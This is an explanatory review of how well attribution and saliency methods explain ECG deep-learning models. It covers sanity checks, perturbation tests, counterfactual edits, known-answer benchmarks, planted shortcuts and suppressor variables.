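If a map reflects what a network relies on, it should change when the network's learned weights change, and altering the parts of the input it ranks highest should change the network's output. Researchers can check both without knowing where the disease shows. Arends and colleagues ran both checks on 12 attribution methods for ECGs, and their results conflict with the earlier comparison in which Grad-CAM did best. A more direct test is to edit the diagnostic sign and record whether the prediction changes.

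### Changing the weights, the seed or the input

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made the weight-randomization test widely known. The researcher computes a saliency map for a trained network, replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then computes the map again and compares it with the original. The researcher repeats this with each next layer down until no learned weights are left. If the map still looks the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

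Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, a photograph classifier, in 17 steps. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. This method is a version of the plain gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, hardly changed either. Maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model.

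Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several rounds of randomization, but the signs of the importance values were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map therefore fell to zero when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, but stayed well above zero when they used absolute values.

In the investor example, suppose random numbers, say −3 and 7, replace the two rates of return. Gradient × Input then gives −300,000 for the 100,000-dollar holding and 7,000 for the 1,000-dollar holding. The first value has changed sign, but it is still by far the larger in magnitude. Similarly, on an ECG heatmap that shows only magnitudes, the R peak could stay highlighted after the network had lost everything it learned.

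Reseeding leaves the training data alone and changes the random weights from which training starts. If the resulting networks have learned the same thing, a good method should give them similar maps. This test and weight randomization work best together, because each has a trivial way to pass:

| Map | Correlation between seeds | Correlation after full randomization |
|---|---|---|
| The recording itself | 1 | 1 |
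| Fresh random noise | 0 | 0 |
| Faithful map of networks that learned the same thing | High | Low |

The perturbation test alters the input instead. The researcher replaces the points that a map ranks highest, runs the network again, and continues down the ranking. If the ranking is faithful, performance should drop quickly. Choosing the replacement values is difficult because no value is neutral on an ECG. Even a flat line has a meaning, since a healthy heart produces a flat ST segment.

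### Twelve methods on 90 networks

Arends and colleagues used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. Software had reduced each recording to its median beat, a single representative heartbeat. They kept the test set to 1,351 recordings from 250 patients because maps take far more computing than predictions. The 90 networks (ten seeds for each of nine diagnoses) still produced more than 1.5 million maps.

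The methods often produced different maps for the same network and recording. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps resembled each other, but neither resembled Gradient × Input maps, as expected of methods that measure different things. Grad-CAM's correlations with Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two supposedly related methods, were below 0.10.

The average correlation between seeds was 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest, at 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, at 0.82. Grad-CAM varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Among the diagnoses, maps were most consistent for first-degree AV block, though the average was only 0.62.

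To save computing time, Arends and colleagues randomized only one network, which detected atrial fibrillation. All the correlations with the original maps dropped within the first three steps, as fast as the network's performance did. Most ended near zero. The correlations for plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation fell more slowly and never quite reached zero, even with every convolutional layer randomized.

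The researchers ran a perturbation test in which they replaced the points each method ranked highest, 1% at a time, until 30% of the input had changed. They interpolated the new values from neighboring points and added some random noise. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which started above 0.95, fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, no better than guessing. It fell to about 0.65 for plain gradient, Gradient × Input and DeepSHAP, and to about 0.75 for most of the others. For Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the networks worked almost as well as before even after the points Grad-CAM ranked highest had been replaced.

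SmoothGrad therefore did best on two tests but was among the three worst on the other. Grad-CAM lost its correlation after randomization, as it should, but failed the perturbation test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, had already found a similar disagreement between randomization and perturbation tests on photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly under randomization, but they beat the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the regions each map ranked highest.

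Part of SmoothGrad's map remains when everything the network learned has been removed. That part comes from the recording and the architecture, which all ten networks share, so it would raise the correlation between seeds whatever the networks had learned. The perturbation result is better evidence for SmoothGrad than its consistency between seeds.

Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are exploratory tools, too unreliable to serve as definitive explanations. Bhardwaj and colleagues agree but point out that the data came from one hospital and the networks all shared one architecture, so some of the instability may come from these networks rather than from the attribution methods.

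### Why Grad-CAM won one comparison and lost another

Suh and colleagues, whose masks over premature beats had favored Grad-CAM, also ran a perturbation test. They divided each eight-second strip into windows of 16 points (64 ms) and replaced each window with its own average, working once from the most important window to the least and once in the opposite order. Along the way, they recorded the network's probability for the correct answer. Their degradation score is the area between the two probability curves, scaled so that the original strip's probability is 1 and the fully perturbed strip's is 0.

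| Method | Arends: AUROC after 30% perturbed (lower is better) | Suh: degradation score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.346 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.65 | 0.875 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.883 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 | 0.888 |
| Random map | Not reported | 0.004 |

Grad-CAM scored worst in the left-hand column but came first in the right-hand column, where it effectively tied with Integrated Gradients (0.885). Plain gradient moved the other way between the two experiments, from near the top to near the bottom.

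The tasks probably explain a good part of this. For the premature beats in Suh and colleagues' study, a map only had to highlight the right beat. A standard 18-layer network of the kind they adapted halves its time resolution five times, which at 250 samples per second leaves one Grad-CAM value for every 128 ms. That gives about six values per heartbeat, which is enough to pick out a beat. A median beat is a single beat, so a map has to distinguish the PR interval from the QRS complex within it.

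Grad-CAM's resolution may have been even coarser in Arends and colleagues' 22-layer network, which halves the resolution every two layers. If their median beats last 1.2 seconds, like those in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025), each beat has 600 time points, and nine halvings would leave one or two. A Grad-CAM map from a layer that late would be almost flat, and its ranking of points almost arbitrary. How informative the maps are therefore depends heavily on which layer they came from.

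The replacement values also affect which methods score well. Averaging a window hardly changes a flat stretch but removes a peak, which favors methods that give importance to peaks, as those that multiply by the input do. Interpolating between neighbors and adding a little noise keeps most of the shape and makes changes of similar size everywhere. This favors the plain gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes. These differences cannot be the whole explanation, since Gradient × Input did well on both tests. In one place, Arends and colleagues describe the noise as multiplying the interpolated value. In that case, points near the zero line would change less, and the test would be weakest on low-voltage signs.

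Scattered damage may also hurt a network more than damage in one place. Each filter in the first layer covers seven consecutive points. If 30% of the points in a lead are altered at random, 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92%, of all seven-point stretches contain at least one altered point. If the same 30% form a single block, about 70% of the stretches remain intact. Grad-CAM's top points form blocks, which are the same in every lead because the first layer here mixes the leads. The plain gradient's top points are more scattered. Some of the difference between 0.65 and 0.92 could therefore reflect the pattern of damage rather than the quality of the ranking. Altering 30% of the points at random would show how much. Suh and colleagues' windows reduce this problem because every method alters the signal in 64 ms pieces.

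Another possible cause is how the studies handled positive and negative importance values. Arends and colleagues ranked points by absolute importance. Suh and colleagues tried both raw and absolute values and reported the raw ones for Grad-CAM, which suggests that their maps contained negative values and that ranking by absolute value gave worse results.

The conflict is unsurprising given the evidence in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites earlier findings that perturbation scores depend heavily on the replacement value and on whether the most or least important pixels are replaced first. In its experiments on eight image datasets, results from one dataset often failed to carry over to another, and it recommends testing methods again for each use.

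A third ECG comparison, *xECGArch* (Goettling, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), ranked 13 methods by perturbation on networks that detect atrial fibrillation. Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that neither of the other studies tested, came first, 24% ahead of the runner-up. According to Arends and colleagues, Grad-CAM-type methods often did poorly. On balance, Grad-CAM looks reasonable for finding an abnormal beat in a strip and doubtful for anything finer. Settling the matter would require running both kinds of perturbation on the same networks.

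### Objections to the tests

Critics of perturbation usually complain that it creates signals no heart could produce. A network may respond arbitrarily to a jagged or flattened stretch because it never saw one in training, so its performance may fall because of the distortion rather than the loss of evidence. One remedy is to retrain the network on perturbed recordings. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained network can learn to use whatever evidence remains, so the test measures which parts of the data are informative, not which parts the original network used. They prefer to limit the damage by masking at most 15% of an image, half the proportion that Arends and colleagues altered.

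Perturbing in the reverse order is a better control. If damage alone ruins the output, then damaging the least important points first should ruin it just as fast, and the area between the curves for the two orders shrinks to zero. Suh and colleagues' score includes this control, which is why a random map gets 0.004. The control doesn't help when perturbing by one map scatters the damage and perturbing by another concentrates it.

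Maps may differ between reseeded networks because the networks themselves differ. One network might detect AV block from the PR interval alone, while another also uses the width of the QRS complex. Arends and colleagues accept that different starting weights can lead to different and equally valid solutions. They also cite the principle that networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical maps, but their networks only have similar accuracy, which is a much weaker condition. The maps could therefore correlate poorly and still be accurate for each of the ten networks.

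A hospital checking one particular network can accept maps that would differ for another network, but a researcher hoping to discover an unknown sign of a disease can't, because the discovery would depend on the random numbers used at the start of training.

Weight randomization has attracted the most criticism. An untrained network still has an architecture, and the architecture alone can produce structure in a map. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has one small filter followed by a ReLU and a sum. Adapted to a one-dimensional signal, their formula for the derivative is

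∂S/∂xᵢ = Σₖ aᵢ₊ₖ · wₖ

Here wₖ are the filter's weights, and a is 1 wherever the ReLU lets the filter's output through and 0 elsewhere. Along a uniform stretch of signal, the pattern of ones and zeros stays the same, so the derivative does too. The derivative changes where the signal changes sharply, which on an ECG is mainly at the QRS complex. This happens with random weights as well as learned ones, which may be why some correlation remained in Arends and colleagues' test. The correlation would persist most easily in maps without signs, such as the plain gradient, where positive and negative values cannot cancel out.

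Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task can also make a method fail the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and two similar maps may both be right. When they used tasks that forced the trained network to use a different part of the image, Guided Backpropagation passed as easily as the plain gradient. Bundle branch block presents the same problem as the digit, because both networks may respond to the QRS complex. Atrial fibrillation was a better choice for the test, because a median beat cannot show an irregular rhythm and the main sign left in it is the missing P wave, away from the tallest part of the trace.

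Binder and colleagues add that a faithful map should not change completely while some learned layers remain. If the lower layers don't respond to a part of the input, random layers above them can't recover it, so the map should give that part little weight both before and after randomization. Many networks, including the one Arends and colleagues used, also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. In a photograph classifier with skip connections, the outputs before and after randomizing a single layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also have kept some resemblance to the original. Neither point explains a correlation that remains after all the learned layers have been randomized.

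A noisy method, on the other hand, passes because of its noise. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the true similarity between maps isn't negative, the usual similarity score is lowest on average when the two maps are statistically unrelated, as random noise makes them. Plain gradients of deep networks behave much like noise, so they do well on the test partly because they are uninformative.

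A method that ignores a network's weights is useless for checking the network, as both groups of critics accept. But the amount of correlation that remains is a poor basis for ranking methods that do respond to the weights.

### Editing the diagnostic sign

All these tests perturb whatever a map highlights. A cardiologist's sign allows a more targeted experiment, because the experimenter knows in advance what to change. For example, the guideline ties first-degree AV block to a PR interval longer than 200 ms. That link is settled for patients, but it is still a hypothesis that a network's score for AV block depends on the length of the PR interval.

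To test it, a researcher could take a recording with a PR interval of 240 ms and move every P wave 60 ms later. The interval shrinks to 180 ms, while the P wave, the QRS complex and the heart rate remain as they were. The effect of the edit is the difference in the network's score:

Δ = S(original) − S(edited)

A control edit of similar size, such as moving the T wave by 60 ms, shows whether the network reacts to any edit. The result determines how to read the network's heatmaps.

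| Result | Likely explanation | If the map highlights the PR interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the PR edit lowers the score | The network uses the PR interval | The match counts in the map's favor |
| Neither edit lowers the score | The network uses something else, or has other evidence to fall back on | The match may count against the map |
| Both edits lower the score | The network uses several features or reacts to the editing | The match remains ambiguous |

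The second row needs a follow-up test because Mehari and colleagues' patients with AV block also tended to have wider QRS complexes, and a network that uses both features might stay confident after one is removed. Lengthening the PR interval in a healthy recording avoids this problem, since the other features then give no support for the diagnosis. If the score rises, the long interval alone is enough to raise it.

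Edits can also test a duration, which a heatmap cannot show. A researcher can change the PR interval by 10 ms at a time and plot the network's score. The score should change most steeply around 200 ms if the network has learned the guideline, but it may change earlier or more gradually if the network has learned from imperfect labels. The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes steadily raising the ST segment or lengthening the PR interval in this way to find when a network becomes unreliable.

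Running the same edits on ten reseeded networks would also help with the earlier objection. If all ten respond alike but their maps still differ, the attribution method is probably at fault.

Arends and colleagues rank explanations on a scale from 0 to 5. Heatmaps are at level 1, and explanations that show how changing the ECG changes the prediction are at level 2. Their example of level 2 is that shortening the PR interval makes a network more confident that the rhythm is normal, but they did not run such an experiment.

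Some signs are harder to edit. Widening a QRS complex by hand without also changing the T wave gives a beat that a real bundle branch block would rarely produce, so the objection about unrealistic signals applies again. Changing both keeps the beat realistic, but then the test can't show which of the two the network uses.

### Letting a generator make the edit

Generative models make more realistic edits because they learn from many recordings what an ECG can look like. In *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework*, Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024) reverse the order of the PR experiment. They first choose how the prediction should change. StyleGAN2, an image generator they adapted to ECGs, then alters the recording to produce that change, and they compare the altered version, called a counterfactual, with the original.

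They began with six networks trained to measure one feature each, such as the height of the T wave or the length of the PR interval. Counterfactuals with a higher PR prediction had longer PR intervals, and those with a lower prediction had shorter ones. The other five networks gave equally sensible results. This test is a useful check on the generator, because a network that measures the PR interval accurately must depend on it somehow.

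Two further networks had medical tasks. One estimates the level of potassium in the blood. Raising its estimate produced taller T waves, longer PR intervals and wider QRS complexes, all of which doctors associate with high potassium. The other detects atrial fibrillation. Raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.92 made the P waves disappear and the rhythm become irregular. A saliency map for the same network highlighted the P wave but did not indicate the rhythm. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an abstract from the same group, reports that all the measured differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

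However, these results don't establish that the potassium network uses all three features. A generator trained on real ECGs learns which features occur together. If the network responded only to the T wave, the generator might still widen the QRS complex, because tall T waves and wide QRS complexes often come from the same patients. The counterfactual would then look medically convincing even though the network ignored the QRS complex. Significance tests cannot detect this, since they only confirm that the features changed. Applying the three changes one at a time and running the network after each would show which of them affect its output.

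Jang and colleagues judged the medical counterfactuals by how well they matched textbook knowledge, which has the same problem as agreement scores. They list as a limitation that the counterfactuals may contradict medical knowledge if a network relies on artifacts in its data, but this is the method's most valuable property for finding out what a network relies on. All seven researchers work for or founded a medical AI company. Outsiders can't fully repeat the analysis because the software that measured the ECG features is proprietary.

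Later work shows how hard it is to separate the network's contribution from the generator's. In an example from *ExECG* (2026), a counterfactual raised the probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712, but it also introduced variation between the peaks that is not directly attributable to the disease. Either the network responds to that variation or the generator added it unnecessarily. Smoothing out the variation and running the network again would show which.

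*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) makes its edits more realistic by using existing recordings, aligned at the R peaks, to build them. But it chooses which parts to change using SHAP, which is itself an attribution method. Its counterfactuals can therefore inherit SHAP's biases, so they would be a poor independent test of attribution methods.

Another kind of generator compresses each beat into a few dozen numbers and rebuilds the beat from them. Patlatzoglou and colleagues trained one on about 3.4 million ECGs from two collections, and it ended up using 80 such numbers. Changing one number at a time smoothly alters features of the beat, such as the height of a wave or the length of an interval. The rebuilt beats differ from the originals by only 0.006 mV per point on average, but models of this type drop faint, rapid detail. If a network relies on that detail, rebuilding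 the beat will change its prediction even without any edit. The test should therefore compare the edited beat with the rebuilt but unedited one, rather than with the original recording.

Counterfactuals can also suggest hypotheses where cardiologists have no diagnostic sign. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* applies Jang and colleagues' method to a network that screens for a weakly pumping left ventricle in patients with left bundle branch block. In one representative patient, the generator raised the predicted risk mainly by making the R waves taller and the S waves shallower. A result from one patient and one generator is weak evidence that the network uses either feature, but researchers could test the two changes by making each separately in many recordings.

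## Calibrating a method on cases with a known answer

Editing a diagnostic sign shows whether one network relies on it, but every new network and every new sign needs its own experiment. Researchers can instead calibrate the attribution method on a task that largely determines which part of the input a network must use. For example, a network that accurately predicts the height of the T wave can hardly avoid using the T wave. Researchers then apply the method to real diagnoses only if its map highlights the expected part.

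### Predicting the height of a wave

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) built a complete procedure on this idea in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*. They cut 2.5-second segments from PTB-XL recordings and trained each network to predict the height of one kind of wave, with a separate output for each of the twelve leads. The correct heights came from the Glasgow software. They ran six experiments, one for each combination of wave (P, R or T) and architecture (shallow or deep). The networks' predictions accounted for 93% to 97% of the variation in R and T wave heights, and 77% to 78% for P waves.

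The researchers then explained each output with plain gradient, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP-ε, and checked whether the maps highlighted the right lead and the right moment. Spatial specificity is the share of importance in the right lead. For the output that predicts the height in lead l, it is

s_l = ‖a_l‖ / Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖

Here aᵢ is the part of the map for lead i, and ‖aᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The result is 1 if all the importance is in the right lead and 1/12 (about 0.08) if it is spread equally across the twelve leads.

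To compute the temporal specificity curve, the researchers cut each saliency map into beats, from 300 ms before the R peak to 500 ms after it, combined the leads at each moment, and averaged over beats and outputs. A method passes if the curve is highest on the wave whose height the network predicts.

Plain gradient was the only method that passed in all six experiments. The other three tended to put their highest point on the R peak even when the network was predicting the height of the P or T wave. In the spatial results, LRP and Integrated Gradients were the most specific in the chest leads, while plain gradient was the most specific in the limb leads and varied less between recordings. Wagner and colleagues chose plain gradient for the rest of their study.

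A method that always highlights the QRS complex automatically passes the two R-wave experiments, so the choice of method depends on the four experiments with P and T waves. The evidence from those four is less clear than the verdict suggests, because the caption to the plotted curves states that all the methods, which would include plain gradient, gave more importance to the QRS complex than to the wave in question. The verdict and the caption could both be true if plain gradient's highest point was on the right wave but more of its total importance was in the QRS complex.

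The bias towards high voltage explains part of the result. LRP-ε and Integrated Gradients multiply by the voltage here, so a little leftover sensitivity at the tall R peak is enough to move the point of highest saliency away from a low P wave. Grad-CAM instead multiplies by the activity of the network's channels, which is probably strongest around the steep QRS complex.

### How firmly the task fixes the answer

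Only two of the six limb leads are independent, because the ECG machine calculates the other four from them. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I at every moment. A network can therefore measure a wave in lead III directly, calculate it from leads I and II, or mix the two. If it takes a fraction λ of its answer from lead III and the rest from the other two, its output is the same for every λ, but the spatial specificity of a plain-gradient map is

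λ / (λ + 2(1 − λ)) = λ / (2 − λ)

This equals 1 if the network uses only lead III, one third if λ is one half, and 0 if the network ignores lead III. The map is faithful in all three cases, so a low score in the limb leads is weak evidence about the method. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that specificity was generally higher in the chest leads, especially V1 to V3. But these are the leads where LRP and Integrated Gradients did better than plain gradient.

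It is also uncertain which parts of the beat should count as important. A network has to find the P wave before it can measure it, and the R peak is the easiest landmark in the beat. Wagner and colleagues concede that their networks might use the R peak to locate the P wave. If so, importance on the R peak is correct, and plain gradient may have passed the test because it missed the landmark. An R peak that is 1% taller is just as good a landmark, so the derivative there could be close to zero. Integrated Gradients can detect the use of a landmark because it compares the recording with a flat line, which has no R peak. A further test could flatten the R peaks in the test recordings and check whether the predicted P-wave heights change, which would show which method was right.

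A method that works on wave heights also may not work on a diagnosis. In the comparison by Gumpfer and colleagues, plain gradient scored below chance on ischemia.

### From wave heights to diagnoses

Wagner and colleagues next trained both architectures to diagnose disease and averaged the plain-gradient maps over the 100 recordings with the highest predicted probability of each condition. For old heart attacks, the maps highlighted the early part of the QRS complex in the leads that guidelines name. For left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the main pumping chamber, they highlighted the R peaks in V5, V1 and V6. This is half of a common rule, the Sokolow-Lyon index, which adds the height of the R wave in V5 to the depth of the S wave in V1. The maps gave little importance to S waves. For left bundle branch block, the R peak in V1 ranked highest, but the main sign is the width of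 the QRS complex, which a heatmap cannot show.

They tested for such rules with concept activation vectors, which represent a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For the concept "wide QRS complex", the researcher collects recordings with a QRS of 120 ms or more and random recordings without one, then measures the activity of a hidden layer for each. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by this activity. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the recordings with the concept.

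The next step measures how the score for a disease changes when the hidden activity moves slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the hidden activity for recording x, and h computes the disease score from it. The final result is the percentage of the disease's recordings for which S(x) is positive. A result near 100% means the concept consistently raises the score, a result near 0% means it consistently lowers it, and a result around 50% means it has no consistent effect.

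Wagner and colleagues used only layers where the linear classifier was more than 70% accurate, because otherwise the vector would not represent the concept well enough. They repeated the test with ten vectors in each of ten trained networks, and accepted a result only if the middle half of the 100 values spanned less than 25 percentage points and excluded 50%.

In both architectures, a wide QRS complex raised the score for left bundle branch block, a high Sokolow-Lyon index raised the score for hypertrophy, and abnormal Q waves raised the score for an old heart attack. Age above 75 also raised the scores for several diseases, and female sex raised the score for a normal heart, effects that a heatmap could not have shown.

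This is better evidence than a match between a map and a textbook because it measures how the network responds. But a concept vector can also capture other features that its examples share. Patients with a wide QRS complex often have inverted T waves too, so the linear classifier could exceed 70% by using both, and the vector would then point towards the combination.

The maps also passed a different kind of known-answer test. A network learned to recognize heart attacks without labels showing which part of the heart was damaged. Wagner and colleagues then sorted 1,952 recordings into two clusters by their plain-gradient maps, and the clusters matched the location of the damage in 90% of cases. Clustering the heartbeats themselves achieved 75%, and clustering the network's hidden activity achieved 61%, below the 64% from always guessing the more common location. The clustering figures are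 best cases, since the researchers used the true locations to choose the clustering settings.

They then clustered the maps for a type of heart attack with no known subgroups. In the shallow network, women made up 69% of one cluster, compared with 53% of all such patients. The researchers looked more closely at ten of these women's recordings and found that doctors today would consider them normal variants, so their labels were probably out of date.

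### Planting the answer in a signal

A researcher can also create the evidence, for example with a simulated heart that could generate ECGs in which only the PR interval differs between two groups. Most synthetic benchmarks use simpler signals. The software in Baer's *xaitimesynth* (2026) adds a short pattern to background noise and records the pattern's position as the reference mask. If the pattern is the only difference between the classes and a network classifies them accurately, the network presumably uses the pattern. Baer warns that this reasoning fails if the software accidentally creates another difference, such as in the average value.

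In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated signals of 150 time steps with a planted pulse, wave, trend or shift in level. The two classes in each dataset differed only in the strength or length of the pattern. In seven of the eight datasets, saliency maps found the stronger or longer pattern more accurately. In the eighth, a shift in level lasted 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other, and the maps for the longer shift were close to random.

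Standardization may be the reason. If the researchers rescaled each signal to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the background outside the shift would average about −0.31 in the first class and −0.57 in the second. A network could then use the background alone to tell the classes apart, and a faithful map would highlight points outside the mask.

Baer and colleagues also ran perturbation tests on the same maps. The results correlated only weakly with the scores against the planted patterns, and the two measures often ranked the classes differently. At least one of them therefore doesn't measure what researchers usually assume it does. The mask is not necessarily the better standard, because when two classes differ only in the strength of a pattern, the evidence for the weaker class is partly the absence of a stronger pattern, and that absence has no location for a mask to mark.

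Testing explanation methods on data with planted answers remains standard practice in 2026. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses four synthetic datasets with known evidence alongside real data. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) extends the approach to forecasting. It argues for planting answers because tests on real data have to perturb the input, so their results depend on how the researcher perturbs it.

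Planting an artifact in real ECGs keeps the rest of the signal realistic. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) set the first second of lead II to a constant high value in half the PTB-XL recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy. When they added the same artifact to all the test recordings, the false-positive rate for hypertrophy rose from 0% to 43%. The network had clearly learned the shortcut, but it still classified more than half of the patients without hypertrophy correctly. It therefore also used other evidence, so a faithful map would also highlight parts of the signal outside the artifact.

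The artifact was also hard to find by looking for unusual cases. Pahde and colleagues grouped the recordings by how the network had processed them. Those with the artifact formed a clear cluster, but the cluster contained half the patients, so it did not look abnormal. An unusual group of internal units did reveal the artifact.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Researchers who plant a shortcut know what to look for, whereas a hospital usually doesn't know which shortcut a network might have learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared the two situations using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other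 images changed the network's prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

The table gives the results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays. The numbers measure how similar two maps look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high.

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
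|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Maps of the shortcut network correctly highlight the tag. But maps of the normal network highlight it almost as much, so a user who sees a bright tag could wrongly reject a good network. Guided Backpropagation has the best score in the first row but also the most false alarms in the second.

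The last row represents a user who doesn't suspect the tag and has only untagged images. Guided Backpropagation gives this user nearly the same map for both networks. The other methods give different maps, but a user with a single network has nothing to compare its map with, and two normal networks can also produce different maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unsuspected shortcut. With the blurred background, the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

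Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. It was 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only concept activation vectors combined with a warning brought the median down to 2. Concept vectors also produced fewer false alarms, but they can only test for a concept that somebody has thought of, so they suit cardiologists' signs, which are in textbooks, better than unknown shortcuts.

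Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, confirmed the false alarms with a more controlled experiment. They trained three sets of networks to tell cats from dogs. For the first set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. For the second it appeared on half of each, and for the third on none. The first set relied on the watermark, and its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

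All five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP-ε, highlighted the watermark in all three sets. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector.

Even in the third set, the watermark may have deserved some importance, because it was unfamiliar to those networks and slightly reduced their accuracy. The five methods did not include plain gradient or Grad-CAM. Still, a map that highlights a shortcut is evidence that the network relies on it only if the map for a network trained without the shortcut does not highlight the same area. The same control is possible for text, where the planted shortcut can be a single word.

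### Inputs that help without being evidence

For the second set of networks, the watermark was unrelated to the animal, but processing it could still have improved a network's predictions. The watermark covers part of the picture, and recognizing it helps to separate it from the fur underneath. An input that improves predictions in this way without being related to the label is called a suppressor variable.

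Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze the simplest case. The label z is +1 or −1. One sensor records the label plus a disturbance d, so x₁ = z + d, and a second sensor records only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. For disturbances of +3 and −3, the values are:

| Label z | Disturbance d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
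| +1 | +3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| −1 | +3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The second sensor, x₂, is useless alone because each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. No single cutoff on the first sensor, x₁, gets all four cases right. But x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly, so the best model gives the inputs weights of 1 and −1. Plain gradient therefore ranks them equally important. In the first row, Gradient × Input gives 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. A perturbation test supports these maps, because setting x₂ to zero makes two of the four predictions wrong.

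The uninformative input can even rank first. If the two sensors have separate but correlated disturbances, Wilming and colleagues show that the ratio of the best weights is

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the disturbances and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so plain gradient ranks x₂ slightly above x₁.

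Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this a basic flaw in current methods. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects for age, and a doctor who sees "age" highlighted may wrongly conclude that it predicts the disease. They argue that for purposes such as checking a model against medical knowledge, a method should give importance only to inputs statistically related to the label. Integrated Gradients, LRP, SHAP and LIME all violate this condition.

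A defender of these methods can argue that a faithful map should highlight x₂ because the model uses it, but that depends on what "use" means. The output changes if someone edits x₂ in the computer and leaves x₁ alone, but it stays the same if the disturbance itself changes, because both sensors then change together. Attribution methods and perturbation tests both measure the effect of editing x₂ alone, so the tests cannot expose the misunderstanding.

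Wilming and colleagues also examine a method called Pattern, which scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the table, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as Haufe and colleagues would want. But Pattern can also give importance to an input that the model ignores, if that input correlates with the output. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that inputs can matter only in combination. If the label is the product of two independent inputs that are each +1 or −1, the two together determine the label, but neither is related to it by itself. A rule that requires each input to be related to the label separately would exclude both.

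Concept activation vectors also come from a linear classifier, so they have the same weakness as the weights in the table. Pahde and colleagues note that distracting signals in the data can turn such a vector away from the concept, and recommend a Pattern-based version when the direction matters.

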